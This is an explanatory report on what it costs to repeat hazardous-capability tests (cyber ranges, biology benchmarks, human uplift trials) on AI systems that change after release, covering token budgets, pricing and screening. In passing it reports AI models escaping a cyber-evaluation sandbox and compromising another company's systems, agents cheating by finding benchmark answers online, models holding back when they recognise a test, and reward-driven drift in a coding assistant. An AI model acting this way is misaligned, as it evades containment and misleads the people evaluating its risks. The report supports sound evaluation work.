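# The cost of repeating hazardous capability tests on AI systems that keep changing

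## Why would one deployed AI system need testing many times?

A hazardous capability test measures whether an AI system can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. AI companies usually run these tests on a new model shortly before release and use the results to decide which safeguards the release needs. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" threshold in biology and chemistry for models that give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

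A pre-release test works best when people use the same system that the company tested. That is roughly true for a model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds) stay frozen until the next release. But some products now keep changing after release. They store notes on past work, gain new tools, or are trained further on what their users did that morning. After a few months, such a product may have gone through hundreds of versions, of which the pre-release test covered only the first. Testing every version would cover the rest, and the total cost would depend on the number of versions and the cost of each additional test.

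### Three families of test

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats a model's danger as a matter of how much closer it brings a particular actor to a particular harmful outcome, given the money, skills and equipment the actor already has. A high score on a hard exam does not by itself make a model dangerous. The same model may help a graduate student a good deal but a state weapons laboratory only a little.

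An automated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that software runs and scores without human involvement. A well-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio describes in its *2025 in Review* as its flagship project of that year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions from the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Some automated tests are agentic, meaning the system works through many steps with tools, for instance to try to break into a practice network. These tests need secure containment as well as scoring. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

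A human uplift study compares what people achieve with and without an AI system. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) defines real uplift as improving an untrained person's practical skills enough for them to carry out a complex technical task competently. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) looked for it in a $1.9 million trial, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, some with language models and the others with only the internet. The models made no significant difference to how many people completed all three core tasks. At the time, AI systems were beating virologists on written questions but giving novices no clear help in finishing laboratory work. A developer who had run only one of these two tests would have had a rather different picture of the risk than one who had run both.

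In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the system by hand, without a fixed list of questions, to find out what harmful help it can give. A virologist might spend a day describing a failing experiment to a model and following up on every vague answer until it is clear whether the advice would have fixed the experiment. This method can reveal capabilities that nobody thought to test for in a benchmark, but the results depend heavily on who is asking.

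All three families share the difficulty of elicitation, which means getting a system to perform as well as it can. A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, and a model that fails with poor tools may succeed with good ones. OpenAI therefore tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best supporting software available. Testers also limit how much text a system may process in one attempt, called the token budget, and a tight budget can make a capable system look weak. Even after this work, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model could do in the world, because people keep finding better ways to use it. A test result can therefore go out of date even if the weights don't change.

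Tests also become less useful over time. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so high that it can no longer distinguish between systems or rule anything out. Companies used to rely on biology benchmarks where models did worse than experts, because a low score was decent evidence of low risk. METR notes that models now beat the experts on most of these benchmarks.

### How one released model becomes many

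In this report, "base model" means the model as released, and "adapted state" means a deployed system's weights, stored memory, learned skills and tools at a given moment. Two customers who bought the same product on the same day can be running different adapted states a month later.

Further training is the most familiar way for one model to become several. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, released the weights of its model Kimi K2.5, and Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, trained that model further to build both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5. A model can also be retrained for a single customer. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that customers of the start-up Trajectory connect an open model to their own work applications, and the platform automatically retrains it on the feedback. Its clients include Harvey and Rogo, which use it to teach models contract analysis and company valuation.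 If each client trains its own copy, one set of published weights becomes as many models as there are clients, and each keeps changing.

Stored memory changes a system without any training. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which agents (systems that act through tools over many steps) built up an external memory of past tasks while the language model's weights stayed fixed. In a simulated household, the agents practised only on harmless tasks and then received harmful instructions from a separate set. The researchers compared the attack success rate, roughly the share of harmful requests that an agent carries out, before and after the practice. On browser tasks, the rate shifted from one category of harm to the next. This is evidence about willingness more than ability. A hazardous capability test already tries to remove refusals, so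 a shift in willingness alone should hardly change its result.

Learned skills affect ability more directly. After completing a task, an agent can save the steps as a procedure to reuse later. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) examines whether a skill saved from one task is unsafe on a later one. It notes that existing safety benchmarks score a prompt or file in isolation, so they do not follow a skill from the task that produced it to the task that reuses it. A library of saved procedures could plausibly let a system do reliably what it once managed by luck, which would be a change in capability.

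Adding tools increases the number of possible configurations fastest. Ten tools can form 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations of one or more, and a tool that is harmless alone may form part of a harmful combination. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that testing before deployment can never cover every combination, and that safety results from testing do not carry over reliably to use. Whether a system meets a hazard threshold can also depend partly on its tools. OpenAI's top threshold for biology, "Critical", can apply to a model that completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat once someone connects it to tools and equipment.

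A tester can at least keep a fixed copy of an adapted agent's state. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), agents had five opportunities to update their memories or skills. The experimenters copied the stored material before the first update and after each one, then tested each of the six copies on tasks that the agent had not seen. The tasks were ordinary, but the same procedure would work for hazardous capabilities. Choosing which tests to run on the copy is harder. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that each existing benchmark shows only part of how an agent has changed. For example, AgentDojo covers exposure to attacks through tools, and R-Judge covers whether a model recognises a risk.

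### Products that retrain on their users

The clearest documented cases come from Cursor. (SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and changed the product's name to Grok Build on 30 November, as Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports. The descriptions below date from before the sale.)

Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), it handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, in this case when users accept its suggestions. The method needs data from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to users and record how they respond. Rolling out a checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.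 Jain calls this pace unusual and says that most other providers release a new model only every few months.

Tab makes short suggestions and seems to pose little hazard. Composer is closer to the systems that hazard tests are designed for, because it edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the same approach applied to Composer. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from users' sessions and turns them into reward signals. It then adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version on a set of coding evaluations to catch regressions, and deploys it if the results are good. A cycle takes about five hours, so running cycles continuously would produce up to 1,752 checkpoints a year.

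Jackson and colleagues mention no test for hazardous capabilities between one checkpoint and the next. This is defensible because the measured changes were small. In a comparison on live users, edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Five hours of this kind of training probably does not turn a coding assistant into a capable attacker. But small changes add up, and some were unintended. At one point training rewarded Composer for asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward function did not penalise code that the model never wrote. Jackson and colleagues caught this drift by monitoring editing rates, which would otherwise have fallen steeply, but a drift in something that nobody measures could continue for much longer. Cursor was also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which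 would multiply the number of checkpoints by the number of organisations.

### Counting the cost

The fixed cost of a test is what it takes to build the test once. For a benchmark this is mostly the work of experts who write and check the questions. The marginal cost is what it takes to apply the finished test to one more state, which for the same benchmark may be little more than computing time. Over a year the two combine as follows:

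**yearly cost = fixed cost + number of states × tests per state per year × marginal cost**

Since tests wear out, the fixed cost has to include replacements for any that saturate during the year.

The middle terms depend on whether states follow one another or exist side by side. A product with a new checkpoint every five hours has up to 1,752 states a year, each too brief to need more than one test. A provider with 50 customers, each running its own slowly changing copy, could count 50 states and test each one monthly, for 600 tests a year. A company that releases a new frozen model every three months runs four tests a year. The fixed cost dominates when there are so few tests, so it makes sense to spend heavily on a good one, whereas at 1,752 tests the total depends almost entirely on the marginal cost.

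How often a state needs a new test depends on how long a result stays valid. In *The AI Evaluability Gap*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) treat this "temporal validity" as a basic property of evidence about an AI system. Under their rule, a decision such as keeping a system in service is justified only while the evidence supports confidence above a threshold, which should rise with the stakes. The rule is conceptual, and they don't give a rate at which old results lose their value. CSIS recommends that government agencies buying AI systems require recurring evaluations and a reassessment after any material change in performance, so each year's total would include the scheduled tests and any that such changes trigger.

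Each repeat of a test takes money for compute, hours of expert work, and elapsed time. Converting all three to dollars would be misleading, because offering higher pay does not quickly increase the supply of suitable experts. According to the METR post, by someone who helped set up the trial with novices, the main barrier to more such trials was talent, especially people who can run the operation well, and money mattered less.

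Elapsed time does not follow the formula. A hundred benchmark runs side by side take about as long as one, while an eight-week laboratory study takes eight weeks regardless of funding. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. A system updated at Composer's pace could go through about 270 checkpoints in those eight weeks. A testing plan has to stay within its limit for each resource separately, because a surplus of one does little to make up for a shortage of another.

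### Screening before a full assessment

Nobody will run an eight-week trial on 1,752 checkpoints. It is more economical to run a cheap test, called a screening proxy, on every state of the system and save the full assessment for the states that look worrying. A full assessment is the most demanding evaluation that a decision about the hazard relies on, and it often includes people.

OpenAI's framework already works this way for new models. Before deployment, every covered model goes through automated tests called "scalable evaluations". These have "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed a capability threshold. An internal safety group then decides whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, has not crossed it, or needs a "deep dive", which can include expert red-teaming and laboratory studies. When OpenAI announced the framework,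 it said that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its tests had to keep up. The arrangement may change, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework.

For adapted states, it is hard to decide what counts as covered. The 2025 text covers incremental updates "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". It also includes a presumption that a model fine-tuned from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capability has risen significantly. This presumption is sensible for light training on a model far below the threshold, but weaker for a base model just under it or for training that continues daily with no planned end. A company can hardly find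 an unexpected increase in an update it did not measure, so it has to run some cheap test even on the states exempt under the presumption. How much that test saves and how much danger it misses depend on its sensitivity (the share of truly hazardous states it flags) and its specificity (the share of the other states it clears).

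## What does one run of an automated test cost?

A run, which takes one AI system through a whole automated test, can cost from less than a dollar to nearly $10,000. The cost depends mainly on how long the system works on each task and how much its provider charges per token. Below, an "attempt" means one try at one task.

Most published prices come from tests of ordinary abilities such as coding and web browsing. The EvalEval Coalition collected many of them in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (April 2026). These prices are a reasonable guide to the cost of hazard tests that work the same way, and some direct figures are now available for cybersecurity tests.

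### Ordinary benchmarks

Question-and-answer sets are usually the cheapest, because the model answers without using tools. HELM, a large Stanford suite covering 42 kinds of text task, cost between $85 and $10,926 per commercial model in 2022. A set of questions about one hazard is much smaller. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual limit on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard academic test, at 64,000 tokens per question. A model that used that whole allowance on each of 300 hazard questions would process 19.2 million tokens. *EarthVerse* (2026), a test of scientific agents, lists a rate of $50 per million tokens for Claude Fable 5, which would put the cost of the run at $960. Most answers are far shorter, so the run would more likely cost a few hundred dollars.

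In an agentic test, the system may take dozens or hundreds of steps per task. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or just under $2 each. A run of ScienceAgentBench, which covers data analysis, cost $13 on average, while a run of Online Mind2Web, which covers web browsing, cost over $450. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of the web test because they expected that run to cost about $20,000. The most expensive single run on GAIA, which combines web search with reasoning, cost $2,829.

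The cost of a run depends as much on the model as on the test. One run of *EarthVerse* cost $3,272 with Claude Fable 5 and $44 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models scored about 85 and 74, respectively.

Some tests require the system to train other models, so the tester also has to rent specialised chips. MLE-Bench consists of 75 data-science competitions and allows 24 hours on one chip for each. That makes 1,800 chip-hours, or $2,700 at $1.50 an hour, and fees for OpenAI's o1-preview model brought the total for one run to about $5,500. PaperBench tests whether an agent can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. One run costs about $9,500, including $8,000 in fees for the older o1 model and $1,320 for a second model to grade the work. METR's RE-Bench is cheaper. Its seven tasks take eight hours each on one to six chips, which costs $140 to $840 before model fees. It is also the closest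 of the three to a hazard test, because it tests research engineering and OpenAI's framework treats AI self-improvement as a risk to track.

### Hazard tests in cybersecurity and biology

The best cost figures for real hazard tests come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent proves that it has broken into a system by retrieving a secret string hidden there. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens costs around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. The full suite that McFadyen and colleagues describe has 71 tasks with five attempts at each, so a run would cost about $3,550 at $10 per attempt.

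Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on the study, paid under $1 per attempt on its easier challenges, up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and close to $100 on a few.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent attacks from its first foothold to a final goal. Its range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an attempt of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An attempt of that size cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models with downloadable weights.

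These sums are small for a government institute or an AI company, but they can be more than a research group can afford. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026), which has 500 tasks on finding security flaws in code, omits every Claude model because testing them would have exceeded the budget.

Prices for biological hazard tests are much harder to find. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which gives agents tasks that could help someone cause biological harm, recommends scoring by algorithm because manual scoring takes too long to keep up with new models. This keeps the marginal cost down but doesn't establish what it is. A written virology exam probably costs about as much as the 300-question set above. Agentic biology tests could cost far more because they can run for much longer. *BixBench3* (2026), a test of ordinary computational biology, allows an agent up to 24 hours or 5,000 messages.

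### How many tokens a hard task needs

An attempt costs more when the task is longer, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how quickly the token requirement grows. It covered 78 of AISI's cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. For each task it took the fewest tokens with which any agent had succeeded and compared them with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship was roughly a power law:

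**tokens needed ≈ a × (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0**

The constant a sets the overall level of token use. A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if b is 1, and about 1.6 times as many if b is 0.7.

No model that AISI tested finished "The Last Ones" on a budget below 30 million tokens. Scaling down from that 20-hour task to a one-hour task gives 1.5 to 3.7 million tokens, which agrees with AISI's remark that an hour-long task takes millions. The same law works less well for longer tasks, giving only 50 to 60 million tokens for a 40-hour week of work, which AISI says takes billions. The scatter around the trend is wide, and AISI has tested it only on cyber and software tasks, so it is a rough guide to setting a budget and does not replace trying a larger one.

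Suppose an agent could finish the range with 30 million tokens, but the tester stops it at 2.5 million. The agent would fail even if the tester repeated the attempt a hundred times, and it would get the same score as an agent that didn't know how to attack a network. Longer attacks need more tokens, so a low token limit cuts them off first, and they are often the most important ones for a hazard test to measure.

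The token budget has a large effect on test results. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, defined here as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task raised the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The Decoder reports a similar finding from Lyptus Research, in which the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget rose from 2 million to 10 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from a large budget than older ones. Among models from the past year, AISI's trend in cyber ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so a tester who keeps budgets low will also underestimate how soon the next model could cross a threshold.

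A tester can check whether a budget was large enough. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it, and convert the difference into percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens:

**growth at the limit = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2**

In this analysis, growth of less than one point counts as weak. The calculation needs no extra attempts if the software records how many tokens each success took. All ten models examined on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds. But a flat curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because poor supporting software can also stop a model from making progress.

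Larger token budgets raise scores much more on some tests than on others. Raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, while raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. If so, a test of written advice about a failed laboratory procedure might need only a modest budget, while a computational biology task might need a large one. This needs testing, because the difference could change the price of a biology test a hundredfold.

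Splitting a fixed budget across several short attempts helps more on some tests than on others. McFadyen and colleagues split a budget across ten attempts and counted a task as solved if any of them succeeded. This raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair software over many steps. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten attempts beat one only when the total budget was close to its 30-million-token limit. A cyber range is probably more like SWE-Bench Pro, since an agent that starts again has to break into the first machine again.

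### Pricing a billion tokens

AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, ten attempts at "The Last Ones", each with up to 100 million tokens, for a total of up to a billion. At a flat fresh-input rate of $4 per million tokens, the ten attempts would cost up to $4,000.

Other estimates have been much higher. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* discusses Breunig's estimate of $125,000 for the ten Mythos attempts. Breunig priced every token at $125 per million, the model's rate for output (the text it writes). Input costs $25 per million, so Crosley treats the estimate as a ceiling.

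The actual bill is usually far lower because most of the tokens are repeats. At every step, an agent sends the model its whole history, and the provider can store the earlier part and charge less to process it again. If every step adds one unit of text, the agent has processed n(n + 1)/2 units after n steps, of which only n were new. New text is therefore 2/(n + 1) of the total, or about 4% for 48 steps.

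*ReproBench* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce known security flaws. The agents' attempts averaged 48 model messages and 3.2 million tokens, most of them cached, and cost $0.89 each, or about $0.28 per million tokens.

*E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, prices the three kinds of token separately:

**cost = fresh input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price**

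For GPT-5.6 Sol, BixBench3 uses an input price of $5 to $6.25 per million tokens. EarthVerse applies $30 per million, apparently the output price, to every token, so its totals are also ceilings. The billion-token example can be redone at $5 for fresh input and $30 for output, assuming that 95% of the tokens are cached input, 4% are fresh input and 1% are output, and that cached input costs a tenth of the fresh price. One attempt then costs $47.50 for cached input, $20 for fresh input and $30 for output, or $97.50 in all.

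| Pricing method | One attempt (100 million tokens) | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Flat $4 per million | $400 | $4,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, nothing cached | $525 | $5,250 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 95% cached | $98 | $975 |
| Mythos Preview, all at the output price | $12,500 | $125,000 |
| Mythos Preview, 95% cached | $463 | $4,625 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, as reported by AISI | $85 | $850 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, as estimated by AISI | $1.19 | $12 |

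The $4,000 figure is about right for an expensive model with caching and about four times too high for a mid-priced one. These estimates are sensitive to the assumed share of output tokens. If output made up 5% of the tokens instead of 1%, with correspondingly less cached input, the ten GPT-5.6 Sol attempts would cost $2,155. Some providers also charge more for long inputs. BixBench3 applied a higher rate to GPT-5.5 calls above 272,000 tokens. A tester can avoid the higher rate by having the model summarise its older history before the input reaches that length.

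### What multiplies the bill

Repeating a test multiplies its cost. Hugging Face estimates that running the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, and that eight runs of PaperBench would cost over $75,000 for one agent. Testers need to repeat ordinary benchmarks to measure how reliable an agent is, but the more pressing reason to repeat a hazard test is that one success may be enough to cause harm. Mythos Preview finished AISI's range in three of its ten attempts, so a single attempt would have had a 70% chance of failing.

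Rarer successes need many more attempts. In Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, a model solved a challenge about misused cryptography in 1.7% of attempts, at $3.81 per attempt. An attacker could expect to spend $224 for each success. A tester who made ten attempts would have an 84% chance of seeing no successes, and would need about 175 attempts, costing $670, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. On a harder challenge about moving through a network, the success rate was 4.16% and each attempt cost $40.18, so a 95% chance of seeing a success would take 71 attempts and about $2,850. Irregular argues that anyone who reports a challenge as unsolved should say how much they spent on it.

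The scaffold, which is the set of prompts, tools and control software around a model, multiplies the cost less predictably. On Online Mind2Web, Kapoor and colleagues paid $171 for one combination of model and scaffold and $1,577 for another, though their accuracies were only two percentage points apart. A hazard tester can't just use the cheaper scaffold, because an attacker might find a better one. *ExploitBench* (2026) tests whether models can exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GPT-5.5 came close to taking control through one flaw with the benchmark's standard scaffold, and ran code of its choice through the same flaw when it used OpenAI's own command-line tool. Testing only the standard scaffold would have missed this success, and testing both roughly doubles the cost.

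Elicitation adds the cost of trying a model at different settings. More reasoning effort failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues, so higher settings are not always better. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models resubmit answers on Humanity's Last Exam raised scores by 9 points without feedback and by 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right. Such feedback is fair in a hacking test, since an attacker can usually see whether an exploit worked, but it would be too generous for many biology questions, where the only way to check an answer is to do the experiment.

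Grading costs almost nothing when software can check for a captured flag, but it can cost more than the attempt when the output is long and open-ended. PaperBench has 8,316 grading criteria across its 20 papers. Grading costs $66 per paper with OpenAI's small o3-mini model and would cost about $830 with o1, compared with $400 for the agent's attempt.

Published prices mostly leave out the cost of secure sandboxes, the isolated environments in which agents run. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which measures the cost of attacking and defending with agents, counts model fees and paid lookup services but not its computing cluster, storage or analysts' time. An attempt on "The Last Ones" needs a network of about 20 simulated machines. Containment also needs skilled people to design and watch it, as the July 2026 escape from OpenAI's test environment illustrates. The $85 for a range attempt is therefore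 best read as the cost of the model alone.

Testers also need to check for cheating. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts for shortcuts and found eight cases in which agents had obtained the benchmark's answers from the internet. They also found real test questions among one scaffold's examples and discarded its results after paying for them. Having a model read all 2.5 billion tokens in their logs at $5 per million would cost $12,500, almost a third as much as the attempts. In a hazard test, cheating can make a harmless system look dangerous, while a system that recognises the test may hold back. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says models are getting better at both in the Axios article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

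Making eight attempts at each of AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks with each of two scaffolds, instead of five attempts with one scaffold, would raise the model fees from $3,550 to $11,360. Grading, containment and transcript review would cost extra.

### How long a run takes

Most automated tests could finish in a day, given enough machines. Kapoor and colleagues cut the time from weeks to hours by spreading their attempts over hundreds of virtual machines. *RangeFactory* (2026) has 1,148 automatically generated cyber ranges and allows an hour for each. Running them one after another could take 48 days, but running them all at once would take about an hour.

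A test run takes at least as long as its longest single attempt, however many machines are used. *AttuneBench* (2026), a conversation test of emotional intelligence, typically took one to three hours per model. Attempts in *MobileCybench* (2026), where agents look for flaws in mobile apps, have a two-hour budget and took up to 135 minutes including setup and shutdown. A single attempt takes eight hours in RE-Bench, 12 in PaperBench and 24 in MLE-Bench.

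Outside testers are often limited more by time than by money. According to Axios, they may share one access point to an unreleased model, with a limit on how quickly they can use it, and some now get days of access where they used to get weeks. Suppose the limit were a million tokens a minute, with cached tokens counted. The ten range attempts would then take almost 17 hours, and the 355 capture-the-flag attempts could take 12 days if they all used their full 50 million tokens. A tester without enough time may lower the token budget to finish, and would again risk mistaking a small budget for a missing capability.

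Setting up a benchmark also takes time. It could take a person-week before Kapoor and colleagues built their shared software, and hours afterwards. The work continues after setup because providers change their interfaces and sometimes replace a model's weights without changing its name. A tester who repeats a test on a commercial model with the same name may therefore be testing a different model.

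### Building and replacing tests

The costs so far have been marginal costs, the cost of running a test one more time. The fixed cost of building a good cyber test is much larger and harder to estimate. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI began by adapting public capture-the-flag challenges. These were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems and rarely included defensive monitoring, so AISI started to build its own ranges with varied operating systems, realistic network layouts and security tools. Specialists have to design these ranges and confirm that someone can complete the attack, and AISI has not published what this costs.

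The most demanding kind of test requires models to exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark that would use such flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that one flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, the flaws alone would cost about $2 million to $4 million for a benchmark with 41 of them, the number in ExploitBench.

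ExploitBench avoids this expense by using flaws that Google has already patched. Each still qualifies for a $10,000 bounty for the first researcher to exploit it in a deployed version, so the tasks are difficult. But a model may have read about a published flaw in training, so a high score could partly reflect memory. Government testers seem to accept this drawback. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart used ExploitBench in their joint evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

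Automatic construction may lower the cost of replacement ranges. RangeFactory combines 287 attack chains with four network layouts each, and the best model in its tests still failed on nearly half of the ranges. But these ranges recombine known parts, so a generator could produce thousands that all become easy at about the same time, once models master the parts.

A test suite loses value as models saturate it, much as a machine depreciates, and this is already happening to AISI's capture-the-flag suite. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that without the limit on tokens, success rates would be too high to estimate time horizons reliably. Larger token budgets therefore make a score more accurate but also saturate the test sooner.

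A rough calculation shows how much sooner. If a model's time horizon doubles at a steady rate, a test remains useful until the horizon reaches the length of its longest task:

**useful life ≈ doubling time × log₂(longest task ÷ current horizon)**

Ten attempts at "The Last Ones" with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $850. At 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimated that the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a test whose longest task takes 20 hours would last about 16 months if the horizon started at 2 hours, but less than two and a half months if it started at 14 hours, the horizon AISI found at 50 million tokens. If the test cost $1 million to build, that is about $64,000 a month in the first case and more than $400,000 a month in the second.

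## What does a human uplift study cost?

Enlarging a human uplift study requires more people, each of whom may have to spend weeks in a laboratory, whereas an automated test can be repeated with more tokens. The best public evidence on the cost comes from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, which describes a trial with 153 novices that the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025.

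### An eight-week laboratory trial

The trial tested whether language models help novices with the laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues recruited mostly undergraduates, all with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 people to an AI group, which could use language models and the internet, and 76 to a control group, which could use only the internet. The trial had five tasks, all using low-risk materials. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Staff gave no technical help, so participants had to work out which protocols, equipment and reagents to use.

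The trial's 153 participants each had 39 four-hour sessions and attended 37 on average, for a total of about 22,600 hours (153 × 37 × 4). METR reports that the trial cost $1.9 million, which is about $12,400 per participant and $84 per participant-hour.

The trial needed many things that a benchmark does not. Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing. The two groups worked in separate spaces, supervised by safety officers. Filters on the control group's laptops and phones blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. A company sequenced the participants' DNA samples, usually within a day. Two coordinators carried samples to staff who did not know which group had produced them. An ethics board and a biosafety committee had to approve the trial before it could start.

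According to METR, designing and piloting the tasks, getting approval, recruiting people and running the sessions took the full attention of four people for over a year. That is at least four person-years, on top of the participants' hours. The results took about six more months to appear. The last session was on 22 August 2025, and the paper by Hong and colleagues is dated 18 February 2026.

The trial's cost falls between METR's figures for two biology benchmarks. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to build, and gives $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of questions on practical research skills. A benchmark can score new models repeatedly, but METR points out that models now beat most biology benchmarks within months, which brings the yearly costs of benchmarks and trials closer together.

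This comparison is fair for a company with a few releases a year. If LAB-Bench stayed useful for a year and the company tested four models on it, construction would cost $725,000 per model. If the company tested 100 adapted states instead, construction would cost $29,000 per state, plus perhaps a few hundred dollars for each run. A trial's cost per state doesn't fall in this way, because its participants can't start afresh with the next state.

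METR's view that money is not the main barrier seems right for AI companies and governments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the trial. University researchers have less money to spend. One researcher interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) had a complete proposal for a neuroscience-based study of how people interact with AI, but had to give it up after losing a grant. The study would have cost $300,000, less than a sixth of the price of the laboratory trial.

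### Smaller and cheaper studies

Leaving out the laboratory saves the most. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio in which people did everything on a computer. Ten people with degrees in non-scientific subjects such as English and film answered written questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks, usually one each. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a virology question to 13 hours for a multi-step virology design problem.

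If everyone had used the full time allowed, the study would have taken about 1,240 participant-hours, roughly a twentieth of the laboratory trial's total. It would have cost about $104,000 at the same $84 an hour. The actual cost could well be lower, since the study needed no reagents or safety officers.

The ten people who answered written questions alternated between working with and without AI, and together they produced nearly 400 answers. Each person served as their own control, which removes much of the effect of differences in ability. Accuracy across the whole study rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, a difference large enough to detect with a sample this small. But ten people are a weak basis for conclusions about novices in general, however many questions they answer. The study also can't show whether someone who picks the right answer about a cell culture could keep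 the cells alive.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a small pilot in a working laboratory. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, which takes about three days, and could make two attempts. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. With groups this small, a difference would be statistically significant under the usual exact test only if one group had at least four more successes than the other.

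The pilot was more useful for finding out where people get stuck. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none, an error no written exam would have revealed. The experimenters also learned that their task was too easy, since most people could get through much of it without AI, although the experimenters had helped those who were stuck. Even a study of this size can take weeks to months, including the design, ethics review and analysis.

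Both studies recruited people who were easy to reach. The Los Alamos volunteers worked at a national laboratory, and most of the people who did Zhang and colleagues' written tasks were staff on hourly pay. This saves on recruitment but may bias the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns that employees of AI companies may be more technically sophisticated than many of the people who pose a threat.

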